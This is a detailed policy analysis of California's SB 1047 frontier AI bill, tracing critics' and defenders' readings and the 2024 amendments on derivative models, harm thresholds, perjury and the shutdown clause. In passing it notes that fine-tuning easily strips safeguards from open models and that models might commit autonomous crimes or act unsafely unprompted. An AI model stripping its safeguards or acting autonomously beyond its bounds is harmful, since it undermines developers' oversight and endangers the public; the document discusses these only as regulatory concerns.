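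Ball claimed that the division could also widen its own jurisdiction, citing a clause that told it to issue guidance by July 2026 on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" for identifying covered models. Such guidance could have influenced how people applied the vague performance test, but the division could not lower the limit of 10^26 operations, which was written into the bill. Ball's claim was premature, but in June the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed letting the division update the definition of a covered model from 2027, which was close to what he had described.

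### Whether every developer needed an exemption

Many people thought that developers needed the state's permission to train a model. In early April, the California Chamber of Commerce reported that developers would have to "make a positive safety determination" before training a covered model (CalChamber, 2024). "Positive safety determination" was the exemption's earlier name, and even then developers who could not make one could train under precautions.

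In late May, Ball still told his readers that anyone who wanted to train a model that could conceivably be covered had to "sign a document under pain of perjury" promising that the model was safe. Several points later in the same list, he contradicted this by correctly explaining that developers who did not want to sign could take a series of precautions and train the model anyway.

Mowshowitz wrote in his Q&A that a developer was never forced to get an exemption. That was correct, because the developer of a covered model could always follow the safety duties instead.

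Both routes carried a risk of perjury, since developers without an exemption had to sign the annual certificate. Chau missed this when he later described a choice between risking a felony by applying for an exemption and spending months or years on "compliance applications." The bill required neither kind of application. A developer decided for itself whether it qualified for an exemption and then told the division why. Mowshowitz made a smaller version of this mistake when he wrote in *Asterisk* that developers could "apply for" an exemption.

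He also described the test for an exemption too generously. According to the *Asterisk* article, a developer could qualify by providing "reasonable assurance" that its model would not have hazardous capabilities. The Q&A explained the phrase as an auditing term for a high but not absolute level of confidence. Alexander used it to answer people who thought the bill demanded proof of safety, paraphrasing it as "you jumped through the right number of hoops."

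The May text required a safety plan to provide "reasonable assurance," but an exemption still depended on the older and apparently stricter standard of reasonably excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability. The safety plan also had to name tests that could meet that older standard. The *Asterisk* article was therefore wrong when it appeared, though the 5 June amendments made it accurate about a month later.

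The exemption was optional, but developers might have needed it in practice to release very capable models openly. Ball called such releases "effectively impossible" without it, and Mowshowitz partly agreed. Mowshowitz thought he could already give reasonable assurance that every public model, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, lacked hazardous capabilities. He was less sure about stronger models, and he advised developers to assume that malicious users would immediately strip the safeguards from any open model.

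### Startups, academics and users of open models

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the bill a disaster and an attack on innovation. He and Howard expected it to discourage research, and Howard thought the division's fees would burden small businesses. Chau claimed the drafters had "literally" specified that they wanted to regulate models that could compete with OpenAI.

At the time, almost none of the people they were worried about had any obligations under the bill. Mowshowitz now estimated that it covered no released model, not even GPT-4, Claude Opus or the available versions of Gemini. He thought the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, then still in training, might reach the computing threshold. Meta later reported training the model with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold.

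The bill's definition of a developer also excluded end users and "an application developer using sourced models." The main safety duties applied only to models that were not derivatives of another model. A researcher studying Llama or a company building a product on ChatGPT would therefore not have had to write a safety plan. The fees were also less threatening than Howard suggested, because only developers who submitted certificates for covered models would have paid them.

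Ball guessed that submitting the exemption paperwork might cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. Even $90,000 is less than 0.1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. Alexander estimated that safety testing would probably add less than 1 percent to the cost of a GPT-5-level model. He did not show how he got this figure, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already ran similar tests. He offered to bet that no big AI company would leave California if the bill passed, and that companies would not report spending a large share of their budgets on compliance. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody could settle those bets.

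Critics had a better case about how many companies the bill might cover in the future. Neil Chilson called the performance clause anticompetitive, for much the same reason Ball had given in February. Mowshowitz replied that the clause existed because a capable model is dangerous however little it cost to train. He agreed that the bill might cover many more companies by 2027, and he was comfortable with that.

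Ball's account of the definition was out of date. In late May he wrote that the bill also covered models with less computing power and lower benchmark scores if they had "similar general capability." The February definition of a covered model had included similar language, but it was removed by 16 April. A reader relying on his post would have thought the bill covered far more small developers than it did.

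### Half a billion dollars of scattered harm

The AI researcher Quintin Pope illustrated the critics' concern with the FBI's report of about $12.5 billion in losses from internet crime in 2023. If 5 percent of criminals used the best open model, he reasoned, that model would have some connection to $625 million of losses, more than the bill's $500 million threshold. Pope argued that the bill would therefore ban any open model better than the existing ones, even if the new model did not increase the damage. He also asked whether the developer of a harmless email-writing model would be responsible if fraudsters attached malware to the emails.

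Under the bill's definition of a hazardous capability, $500 million in damage counted only if it came from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human. Thousands of unrelated email scams would not qualify. The definition also required that the harm be much harder to cause without a covered model. This would usually have excluded Pope's model, which added nothing to the damage, although Mowshowitz admitted that the comparison needed rewriting.

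The definition was less clear about "other threats to public safety and security" of "comparable severity" to the listed harms. Mowshowitz argued that this could not mean anything costing $500 million, because legislators would then have had no reason to mention critical infrastructure or autonomous crimes separately. This is a good legal argument, since courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless.

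One reader of the Q&A found the argument fairly persuasive but wanted to hear from a lawyer. Another noted that the bill did not define "severity" and that the word could plausibly refer to cost. A court could then decide that the phrase included both worse harms that cost less and milder harms that cost more. On that reading, the specific categories would still have a purpose, but the phrase would put almost no limit on what the bill covered. The same reader objected to Mowshowitz's confidence, since having an argument that the bill does not apply does not mean that it "very clearly" does not apply.

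In his list of misconceptions, Mowshowitz wrote that the bill very clearly did not apply to $500 million of diffuse harm, such as from medical errors or phishing emails. Later in the Q&A, however, he accepted that many small incidents could count if they added up to "at least billions of dollars" of harm that would not otherwise have happened.

The shorter guides conveyed little of this uncertainty. In *Asterisk*, Mowshowitz wrote that a model had to "directly enable" the harms. The word "directly" does not appear in the definition, and it makes a big difference to Pope's question about emails. Alexander's post listed weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, but left out the threats of comparable severity. He then assured readers that the bill was "just about nukes and hacking the power grid."

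In the 5 June text listed on FastDemocracy, legislators narrowed the definition. The other threats now had to be "grave," and autonomous crimes counted only if they caused bodily harm, theft or property damage. These changes made Mowshowitz's interpretation more likely to hold up in court, but "comparable severity" remained undefined.

### Four developers under the May text

The table applies the bill as it stood in May to four developers.

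| Developer | Is the model covered? | Could it get an exemption? | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic fine-tuning an existing Llama model | No | Not needed | None |
| Startup with a cheap model that matches the best of 2024 | Yes, if the best of 2024 is as good as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Yes, with strong enough evidence of safety, or if a better model already has one | The same as the laboratory's |
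| Firm copying an exempted model | A plain copy counts as a derivative; a version trained from scratch is covered | Yes for the retrained version, but not just because it matches the original | No safety plan for a plain copy; the same as the laboratory's for a retrained version |
| Laboratory training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes, on the same terms as the startup | All safety duties, or a shorter list with an exemption |

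The laboratory had the most duties. Before training a model without an exemption, it had to protect the model's weights from sophisticated thieves, be able to shut the model down, and follow official guidance and industry best practices. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out. The protocol had to describe the tests the laboratory would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The laboratory could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

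After training, the laboratory had to test the model. If the results were good, it could still claim an exemption in a sworn certificate. Otherwise, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release, and it could not release the model if the risk was still unreasonable. After that, it had to review its protocol and certify its compliance every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

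An exemption removed most of this work, but the laboratory would still have had to report some incidents, such as a model behaving unsafely without being asked to. It would also have had to give employees a way to report violations anonymously and, if it sold access to the model, publish its prices.

The startup had the same duties as the laboratory, however little it had spent on training. Its easiest way to get an exemption was to show that its model scored lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that was already exempt, and was no more capable overall. By 2026 there might have been many better models to compare it with, but if their developers had been unable to get exemptions, the startup would have had to make the safety case itself.

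The third developer's case shows another mistake in the *Asterisk* article. Mowshowitz wrote that the exemption would help developers "replicating models that are already proven safe." But the comparison required lower scores, and a faithful replica would score about the same as the original. A firm that trained an equally good model from scratch would therefore not have qualified through the comparison and would have needed its own evidence of safety. On 5 June, legislators changed the test to "equal or lesser general capability," which gave replicas the treatment Mowshowitz had described.

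The academic had no duties because the existing Llama models were below the threshold. If Meta had released a covered model and the academic had fine-tuned it, Meta would have kept the main safety duties. But Mowshowitz's advice that people working with derivative models had to do "nothing" was slightly too simple. The May text required "a developer" to report safety incidents affecting a covered model, and a fine-tuned version of a covered model could arguably count as a covered model itself. The academic might therefore have had to report a serious incident within 72 hours. In June, legislators limited this duty to developers of non-derivative models.

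## May to August 2024: drafting flaws the defenders conceded

The guides that answered SB 1047's critics in May 2024 also identified flaws in the bill that needed fixing. In *Asterisk*, Mowshowitz wrote that it had "two known implementation problems": the definition of a derivative model and the comparison used to decide whether a model had made a harm easier to cause. His longer Q&A added several smaller faults, and Scott Alexander listed a few more. Critics had found many of these flaws first. Mowshowitz credited critics by name, including Brian Chau, whose other claims about the bill he called "ludicrous hyperbole."

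### Derivative models with no limit on further training

Under the May text, a derivative model was a modified or unmodified copy of another model, or a combination of a model with other software. The definition excluded only models trained entirely independently. It set no limit on modifications, so a company could take another developer's model, train it for ten times as long and still have a derivative. This mattered because the bill placed its main duties on developers of non-derivative models.

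Quintin Pope pointed out that someone could do this to any open model, however harmless it was when released. Chau and the political scientist Jon Askonas made similar points. Alexander thought the situation unlikely, since anyone with tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing power should probably build their own model. But he admitted in Astral Codex Ten that the law was vague and that the first developer "would have to trust a judge to say 'no, that's stupid.'"

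Chamber of Progress, an industry group, had complained about derivative models in an April letter, before any of the May guides appeared and for a different reason. *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) argued that the bill gave special treatment to the largest companies' models and anything built on them, which would discourage new companies from training their own. The missing limit strengthened this argument, because even a company planning an enormous training run could avoid the main duties by starting from an existing model.

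In Mowshowitz's example, an imaginary company called Acme takes Llama 3 400B, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, and adds 10^27 FLOP of training to produce the far more capable Acme-5. The added training is about 26 times the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP Meta reported using for the original. At Jack Clark's estimated prices, it would have cost Acme between $700 million and $1.1 billion.

Mowshowitz read the May text as making Meta responsible for Acme-5, but that depends on whether Llama 3 was itself a covered model. Meta's reported figure put Llama 3 below the 10^26 threshold, so Meta had no duties under the bill unless the model qualified through the performance clause. Acme-5 was well over the threshold, but as a derivative it was also exempt from the main duties, so probably nobody would have had to write a safety plan for it.

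If Meta had instead used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, Llama 3 would have been covered, and Meta would have had the problem the critics described. To claim an exemption, Meta would have had to rule out hazardous capabilities even after later modifications, which the bill defined to include additional training. Nobody could have ruled out that another 10^27 FLOP of training would add such capabilities. Without an exemption, Meta's safety plan would have had to address dangerous derivatives that other companies might build.

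The table shows who would have had the main duties for Acme-5 under each version of the rule.

| Rule | Further training that shifts responsibility | If Llama 3 used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | If Llama 3 had used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| May text | No amount | Probably nobody | Meta |
| Mowshowitz's proposal | 25% of the original compute or 10^26 FLOP, whichever is lower | Acme (limit: 9.5 × 10^24) | Acme (limit: 3 × 10^25) |
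| 5 June text | More than 25% of the original compute | Acme (limit: 9.5 × 10^24) | Acme (limit: 3 × 10^25) |
| Final text | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP costing more than $10 million, if the original model is covered | Acme, because its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Acme |

Some critics overstated the flaw. xlr8harder, a pseudonymous Twitter user, said that a developer arguably could not even release untrained weights. But an untrained model could not have been a covered model, so its developer would have had no duties. For small models, the flaw let the later developer escape responsibility without shifting it to the first developer.

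### How legislators repaired the definition

The 5 June amendments adopted the 25 percent limit without Mowshowitz's alternative limit of 10^26 FLOP. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz called the change "The Big Fix" and wrote that it was "essentially how I suggested this clause be fixed." Developers that let others fine-tune their models also had to give those fine-tuners enough information to work out whether they had passed the limit.

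The percentage rule lasted about two weeks. On 18 June, the Assembly privacy committee considered a version of the bill that replaced it with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, close to a quarter of the 10^26 minimum for a covered model. A company could check whether it had reached the new threshold without knowing how much computing power the original developer had used.

The fixed threshold also moved responsibility to the second company sooner when the original model was very large. Suppose a second company adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. The limit would be 10^26 under Mowshowitz's proposal and 2.5 × 10^26 under the 5 June text, so the original developer would remain responsible under both. Under the fixed threshold, the second company would become responsible.

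In August, legislators added the condition that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. Nathan Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that the dollar figure was permanent, so no agency could later extend the bill to smaller fine-tuning projects. A company also had to reach the whole threshold through its own fine-tuning, because an open model might already have been fine-tuned by an unknown amount before its release. At Clark's prices, 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost between $21 million and $33 million, so the $10 million condition would have made little difference until computing became much cheaper.

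The August amendment introduced a new mistake. In the final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, a fine-tuned copy counts as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes almost all ordinary fine-tuning, which costs far less. Once 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost less than $10 million, no fine-tuning could have met both conditions unless the state raised the computing threshold. The drafters seem to have added the same cost condition to the definitions of a covered model and a derivative, although it made sense only for covered models.

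Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, published in August, said that the original developer was responsible for fine-tuned versions that cost less than $10 million. That was almost certainly what the legislature meant. The drafting mistake might not have mattered much in court, because developers had to consider the risks of fine-tuning in their safety plans anyway, and the original model could have "materially enabled" a harm. Still, Mowshowitz should have caught it, since his guide went through the bill's definitions.

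The final text fixed the main problem, since Meta would no longer have been responsible for Acme-5. A smaller gap remained for models that started below the threshold. Because the lower fine-tuning limit applied only to covered models, a company could add slightly less than 10^26 FLOP to an uncovered model and argue that nobody had done enough training to be its developer.

### What Mowshowitz refused to concede

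Many developers of open models wanted their responsibility to end when someone else changed the model at all, not only after expensive further training. Nick Moran compared the bill's rule to a ban on selling blank books because a buyer could write something dangerous in one. He imagined a developer that kept chemistry and weapons out of its training data, and someone else who then fine-tuned the model on chemical weapons manuals.

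Mowshowitz replied in the Q&A that this was a good example of what the original developer should worry about. Writing a dangerous book takes much more work than making a blank one. If a little fine-tuning can make a model useful for chemical weapons, the original developer did most of the work. He asked why the law should allow the release of a highly capable model that anyone could make unsafe at almost no cost.

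None of the amendments removed the bill's potential limits on open-weight models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed to research showing that fine-tuning can easily remove a model's safeguards. Meta probably could not stop people from doing this to Llama, so withholding the weights might be its only way to comply. Mowshowitz accepted this drawback for very dangerous models. The disagreement was about policy, so a clearer definition could not have settled it.

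Mowshowitz was more receptive to a case raised by the AI researcher Charles Foster. In it, developer A releases a safe model, developer B releases an unsafe one, and developer C cheaply combines them. Foster thought A was clearly not at fault, but the bill treated a combination with other software as a derivative of A's model. Mowshowitz admitted he might not have noticed this problem without Foster. The final text excluded harms from such a combination unless the covered model added significantly to what the other software could do. This protected A if its model was incidental, but left harder cases to the courts.

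### Comparing harm with a world without covered models

The second serious flaw was in the definition of a hazardous capability. A model had one only if a listed harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause in a world with no covered models. In May 2024, when probably no released model was covered, this meant comparing the new model with everything already available. The problem would appear later, once ordinary businesses used covered models every day, because the comparison would still be with a world that had none.

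Read literally, the definition could blame a developer for a terrorist attack even if its model had told the group nothing about weapons. If most offices used covered models to schedule meetings, answer email and run payroll, a terrorist group might do the same. Without any covered model, the group would work more slowly and might find its attack significantly harder to organize. The developer of its office assistant could therefore be blamed, although many harmless models could have done the same work. Mowshowitz thought the law should distinguish a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb from one that manages payroll taxes and so helps someone afford to hire a bomb-maker.

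Mowshowitz proposed comparing each new model with what people could do using covered models already known to be safe. The office assistant would pass this test because safe models could do the same work, while two equally dangerous models would both fail. If the test instead asked whether the harm would have been harder to cause without that particular model, two companies that released equally dangerous models could each escape blame by saying that the criminals would have used the other's.

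The 5 June text came close to this by changing the comparison to a world without access to a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty ..." so people in that world could still use exempt models. Foster noticed this effect, and Mowshowitz wrote that the change addressed his other major concern.

But the wording was circular. A model qualified for an exemption if it lacked a hazardous capability, and whether it had one depended on how much harder the harm would be to cause without the models that did not qualify. A developer could have assumed that its own model qualified, counted it as still available to criminals, and concluded that the harm would be no harder to cause. A judge would probably have rejected this argument, but Mowshowitz's proposal avoided the problem by referring to *other* models known to be safe.

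The repair did not last past June either, because the Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption it depended on. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thought the bill was good overall, regretted the change in a later update to *Thoughts on SB 1047*. He wrote that developers could still argue that a model was too weak to be dangerous, but that a company behind the frontier could no longer claim an exemption before training, which would raise its costs.

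The final text applied to harm that a covered model or its derivative had "caused or materially enabled", with no general comparison with safe models. Calvin explained that a developer would not be responsible if a criminal could have made an equally dangerous model from scratch and access to the developer's model had not helped. Payroll work would probably also have fallen outside this standard, because it contributes so little to building a bomb.

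Part of Mowshowitz's concern remained in an exception for public information. A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative." If ten safe covered models would all answer a question, but the answer was hard to find elsewhere, the exception did not apply. Courts would have had to decide how much credit to give a developer whose model added nothing to what safe models already offered.

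### The smaller faults

The easiest flaw to fix was that inflation would have reduced the real value of the $500 million damage threshold. At 3 percent annual inflation, the threshold would have been worth about $372 million in 2024 dollars after ten years, so the bill would gradually have covered less serious harms. On 5 June, legislators amended the bill to adjust the threshold annually from January 2026, and the final text kept this change.

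Legislators only partly fixed the clause covering "other threats" of comparable severity. Mowshowitz thought its meaning was clear enough but wanted to reassure critics by adding that the damage had to be acute and concentrated. He also suggested excluding occasional harms from useful abilities, such as medical mistakes, and crimes that a model assisted only by making someone generally more productive. In June, they added the word "grave" and kept the rest of the clause. The final exclusions for public information and software combinations would have helped some developers, but the bill never required the damage to be concentrated.

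Alexander had also wanted more clarity about phishing emails that help a criminal attack a power plant. The final text applied only if the model conducted the attack or provided "precise instructions for conducting" it. This mostly answered the question, because a phishing email doesn't give instructions for an attack, but someone reading the bill broadly could still argue that sending the email is part of conducting the attack.

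He had also called the bill's definition of a full shutdown "a little ambiguous" about copies of open models outside the developer's control. The 5 June text made clear that developers did not have to shut down those copies. The committee's June summary then listed "a covered model" without saying who controlled it, although the same document stated that open source developers had this duty only for models they controlled. The final text fixed the ambiguity by restoring the words "controlled by a developer."

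Mowshowitz did not share Jeremy Howard's worry about fees on small businesses, but he suggested waiving them because doing so would cost little and remove a talking point. Legislators never adopted a waiver. The June versions still included the power to charge fees, but by then the $100 million cost test already excluded small developers. In August, legislators removed the Frontier Model Division, which would have charged the fees, from the bill. The official digest in LegiPlex's copy of the final bill no longer mentions the fees.

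Defenders also conceded that the bill's clause on performance benchmarks was vague. Alexander admitted that the bill did not say which benchmarks counted, but thought official guidance and common sense were the best available answer. Mowshowitz wanted to keep the clause and clarify what performance "in 2024" meant. Greenblatt preferred to drop it and rely on the 10^26 threshold, partly because developers can game benchmarks. Legislators dropped the clause in June.

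Legislators did not act on two of Greenblatt's other concerns. He thought $500 million of damage was probably too low a bar for restricting open models, and suggested reserving the rules for much larger dangers, such as helping a small team kill more than a million people. He also wanted to limit which future methods developers had to consider when assessing what others might do with their models, for example to those invented within two years. The final bill kept the $500 million figure and set no time limit on the later modifications developers had to assess.

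### Whether the guides caused the changes

The strongest sign that Mowshowitz influenced the bill is the 25 percent rule. In the Q&A, he considered limits of 10, 25 and 50 percent and recommended 25, which appeared in the bill about a month later. Wiener had also told him directly whether he would support a federal law overriding the bill, and according to Alexander, *Asterisk* had asked the senator's office about the shutdown clause. Wiener's staff could therefore easily have known about the proposal.

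But Dan Hendrycks, whose center's political arm was one of the bill's sponsors, had proposed a similar limit, and Foster's objection about combined models was a reply to him. A sponsor had a much more direct way to change the text than a newsletter did. Hendrycks and Mowshowitz might also have developed the idea together or taken it from the same critics. The matching number alone is not enough to tell which happened.

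In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated 20 May, Wiener wrote that he was considering changes to the definitions of covered and derivative models after meeting with people from the open source community, startups and academia. He mentioned a "flurry of posts on social media," some thoughtful and some inaccurate, but did not name any of the guides.

News reports described pressure from the bill's opponents. As the bill moved to the Assembly, Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears of another Donald Trump presidency* called derivative models "the most contentious issue" and reported that Andreessen Horowitz and other investors were discussing the issue with Wiener. In Transformer's *Wiener*, Wiener said developers would not be liable for models that others had significantly fine-tuned, and promised amendments to clarify this. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill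 California Public Safety Bill* described the same promise as an attempt to placate open source developers.

Opponents had reason to see the amendments as their own achievement. In his newsletter, From the New World, Chau described Wiener's latest changes as coming amid a backlash that included a letter from more than 140 startups, a statement by the AI Alliance, an industry group, and a campaign by Andreessen Horowitz. Mowshowitz also blamed the cost test on pressure from opponents. Wiener adopted that test on the same day as the 25 percent rule, so he was not just following Mowshowitz's list.

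In August, Wiener credited the last amendments to Anthropic and others in industry. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* quoted his statement that earlier changes had accommodated "the unique needs of the open-source community." Mowshowitz wrote only that many of the suggestions he had considered were now in the bill. The guides may have helped the sponsors choose a workable rule for derivative models, but the public evidence suggests that the critics and companies Wiener was negotiating with had more influence.

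## August and September 2024: the guide to the final bill and the charge of misrepresentation

In mid-August 2024, the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the last large set of changes to SB 1047. Mowshowitz reread the whole bill and published his *Guide to SB 1047*, in which he called it the best light-touch bill "we are ever going to get." He also accused some of its opponents of deliberately spreading false information, as did other supporters. By then the text had changed so often that a criticism that was fair in July could be false by September.

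### How the guide is built

The guide opens with what Mowshowitz called the one thing to know: apart from a few whistleblower rules, the bill did not apply to anyone below its spending thresholds unless they rented out a very large computing cluster. Two short summaries follow, then a list of what they leave out, and then a long reading that quotes the main clauses and restates them in plain English. Readers can check his paraphrases against the quoted clauses and see some of his mistakes.

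Much of the final bill depended on the word "reasonable," so Mowshowitz explained it. Reasonable care is the caution an ordinarily sensible person would use in the same situation, taking into account the cost of a precaution. His example of someone failing to use reasonable care, borrowed from a legal website, was a driver who runs a stop sign at night while speeding with the headlights off. He wrote that the phrase ultimately means whatever judges and juries decide after hearing the evidence.

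He listed many duties from the May text, such as cybersecurity, a shutdown capability, a safety and security protocol, and testing before release. A developer now also had to publish its protocol, with redactions only for public safety, trade secrets and other legally confidential information. It had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, take reasonable care to make the model's actions traceable to it, hire an auditor every year from 2026, and tell the attorney general about a new model within 30 days.

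Mowshowitz considered SB 1047 essentially a transparency bill. Companies would write their own safety plans, and outsiders could read and criticize them.

The attorney general could still seek fines of up to 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, now based on the cost of the model's training compute. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million, far less than the $500 million of damage that could count as a critical harm. A company could also owe damages, and the people it had harmed could still sue it.

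Here the guide's summary was narrower than the clause it quoted. Mowshowitz wrote that the attorney general could fine a developer whose violation caused or materially enabled "critical harms." The clause covered violations that caused any death, injury, theft or property damage, as well as any imminent threat to public safety. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an article from the Washington think tank Brookings, contains a similar mistake. It says that the attorney general could sue only when critical harm had happened or was imminent. The attorney general could seek an injunction over any violation, although, as Calvin noted, California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

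The guide ends with 30 objections and replies. Mowshowitz labeled nine of the objections false, one moot, and two a mixture of both. He called 15 simply "objections" and dismissed the remaining three as not really objections to the bill. The "moot" label was useful because it could cover a complaint that had been right about an earlier draft.

His replies to the plain objections were often more careful. On audits, for example, he admitted that some of the money would go on paperwork. He cited a prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance of audits being available for less than $500,000, but warned that hardly anyone had traded in it. He thought audits were very unlikely to cost more than 1 percent of a model's training compute. Three annual audits at $500,000 each would cost 1.5 percent of the compute bill for a $100 million model, so his estimate required somewhat cheaper audits or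 a more expensive model, but the cost would have been small either way.

He also listed three good reasons to oppose the bill: not believing that AI could cause catastrophes, rejecting regulation on principle, and wanting companies to release models even when doing so was negligent. He allowed that someone could also expect higher costs than he did. Dean Ball, who was open to separate rules on audits, whistleblowers and transparency, does not fit any of the three main categories.

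### The clauses that legislators removed

The August amendments removed the perjury clause, the "reasonable assurance" standard and the Frontier Model Division, three provisions that supporters had spent months telling critics they misunderstood. Mowshowitz wrote that many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, which had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, but the reasons for removing each provision differed.

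The startup accelerator Y Combinator had claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Scott Wiener answered Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in a letter on 1 July, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He called the claim "categorically false" because perjury requires an intentional lie.

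Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August in a letter from its chief legal officer. The firm accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury but made a better argument. Senior officers would have to swear to the nature and size of the harms their model might cause, and to the risk that their safety plan would fail. These were judgments about the future, and officers might fear prosecution for leaving something out. The firm predicted that the officers' lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less informative.

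Calvin wrote that the unsworn statements replacing the certificates would fall under existing law on false documents. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) described the change as a response to concerns that prosecutors might misuse criminal penalties. Brookings doubted that the change would make much difference in practice, because perjury convictions are so rare. The amendment seems mainly to have eased that fear of misuse, although Andreessen Horowitz had found a real weakness in asking people to swear to predictions. None of these accounts attributes this particular change to Anthropic.

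Brian Chau treated the change as an admission that earlier versions had made publishing a model a crime. In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, he wrote that the bill had "genuinely improved" and would now only fine researchers for publishing open models instead of having them arrested. But no version had made publishing a model a crime, and removing a penalty for lying does not suggest that one had.

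The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" was more substantive. Opponents had described the old standard as a demand for proof, and Brookings reports that a group of Caltech researchers called it "virtually impossible" to meet. They were wrong, because the bill had stated since 5 June that the standard did not demand certainty. But Andreessen Horowitz correctly pointed out that the bill never said what "reasonable assurance" did mean.

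Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. Brookings thought the misrepresentation had probably helped to remove the old standard. It also thought the new standard would mean less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty, because courts have applied it for centuries. The amendment therefore cleared up a confusion, replaced a vague term and lowered the standard. Mowshowitz called the old complaint moot and false, but he also listed the lower standard among the bill's compromises. He worried that if the whole industry was careless, carelessness might count as reasonable.

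An opposing industry coalition that included the Computer and Communications Industry Association then objected, in a letter of 23 August (CCIA, 2024), that the replacement, "reasonable care", was also too vague when the risks were speculative.

Removing the Frontier Model Division was the clearest concession to Anthropic. According to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the company thought the Division's detailed guidance, backed by penalties before any harm had occurred, was too inflexible for such a young technology. Calvin explained the removal more generally, saying that stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead."

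In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball called Anthropic's letter sensible and wrote that he had hoped for a workable compromise, but that the Division "still exists in all but name." Calvin's overview partly supports him on the Division, whose three most important jobs (updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors) moved to the state's Government Operations Agency. The agency's rules for auditors would be binding, whereas the Division would only have issued guidance. Anthropic raised a similar concern about the agency in its August letter.

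Chau went further and wrongly wrote that legislators had merely renamed the Division the "Board of Frontier Models." The amendments the Assembly privacy committee proposed in June already included both, with the Board supervising the Division. In August the Board grew from five members to nine. Developers had to consider the agency's safety guidance but did not have to follow it.

The amendments reduced the worry about an overreaching regulator, but Mowshowitz went too far in declaring it moot. One reader of the guide on LessWrong imagined Newsom seeing an offensive image made by Grok, xAI's model, and asking the attorney general to use the law to shut Grok down. The case would probably have failed because an offensive image is not a critical harm, but an unfriendly official could still have searched a company's safety protocol for some other violation.

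The most important August change attracted much less public argument. Anthropic asked legislators to limit penalties imposed before any harm occurred, and the legislators restricted fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Mowshowitz called this "a huge change" and found it "rather scary," because a fine after a catastrophe may come too late. Brookings thought the change made the bill significantly less protective.

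Wiener had already described the bill as if it worked this way. In his July letter, he wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs." The June text that the Assembly privacy committee analyzed had no such limit on fines. His description made the bill sound considerably milder than it was, at a time when he was correcting other people's errors.

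### The shutdown clause

Developers of open models feared that the required "full shutdown" included copies that other people had downloaded. The definition changed three times between May and August, so whether critics misread the clause depends on which version they read.

| Text | What a developer had to be able to shut down | Did this include copies that others had downloaded? |
|---|---|---|
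| Spring | The model, with all copies and derivatives, on machines in the possession of "a person" | Yes, if read literally |
| 5 June | The same, but on machines held by the original developer or a computing cluster's operator | No, if the developer had offered the model under a standard public license |
| 20 June | Training, "a covered model," and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Unclear |
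| August | Training, "a covered model controlled by a developer," and derivatives that a developer controlled | No |

The spring wording was the hardest on open models. The bill defined a "person" as almost any individual, company or private organization, so the definition literally extended to every copy in the world. Brookings wrote that versions before 20 June had "unambiguously required developer control of the model," but in the 5 June text Wiener replaced "a person" with more specific words. The literal text therefore supported the critics in April and May, though Wiener wrote that he had never meant to include models outside a developer's control.

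The 5 June exception for public licenses excluded a model obtained under a license that the licensor had not granted "on a discretionary basis" and that the parties had not negotiated separately. The California Chamber of Commerce complained to the Assembly privacy committee that the exception was "unnecessarily difficult to interpret." The committee proposed a simpler list, which became the 20 June definition.

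Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July that the latest amendment made it "crystal clear" that developers did not have to shut down models that had left their possession. Andreessen Horowitz replied that it did not. In the new list, the words "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to "a covered model".

The bill's text and legislative history provided a good answer to this. The bill counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a downloaded copy belonged under the part of the list that required control. If "a covered model" already included every copy, the reference to control would have been pointless for unmodified copies. The committee had also written that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control." Andreessen Horowitz's own letter noted that courts consult a law's purpose and legislative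 history when its words are ambiguous.

A court would probably have agreed with Wiener. But an exact copy of a covered model is also a covered model in the ordinary sense, and a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights would have wanted more certainty than a prediction of how a court would rule.

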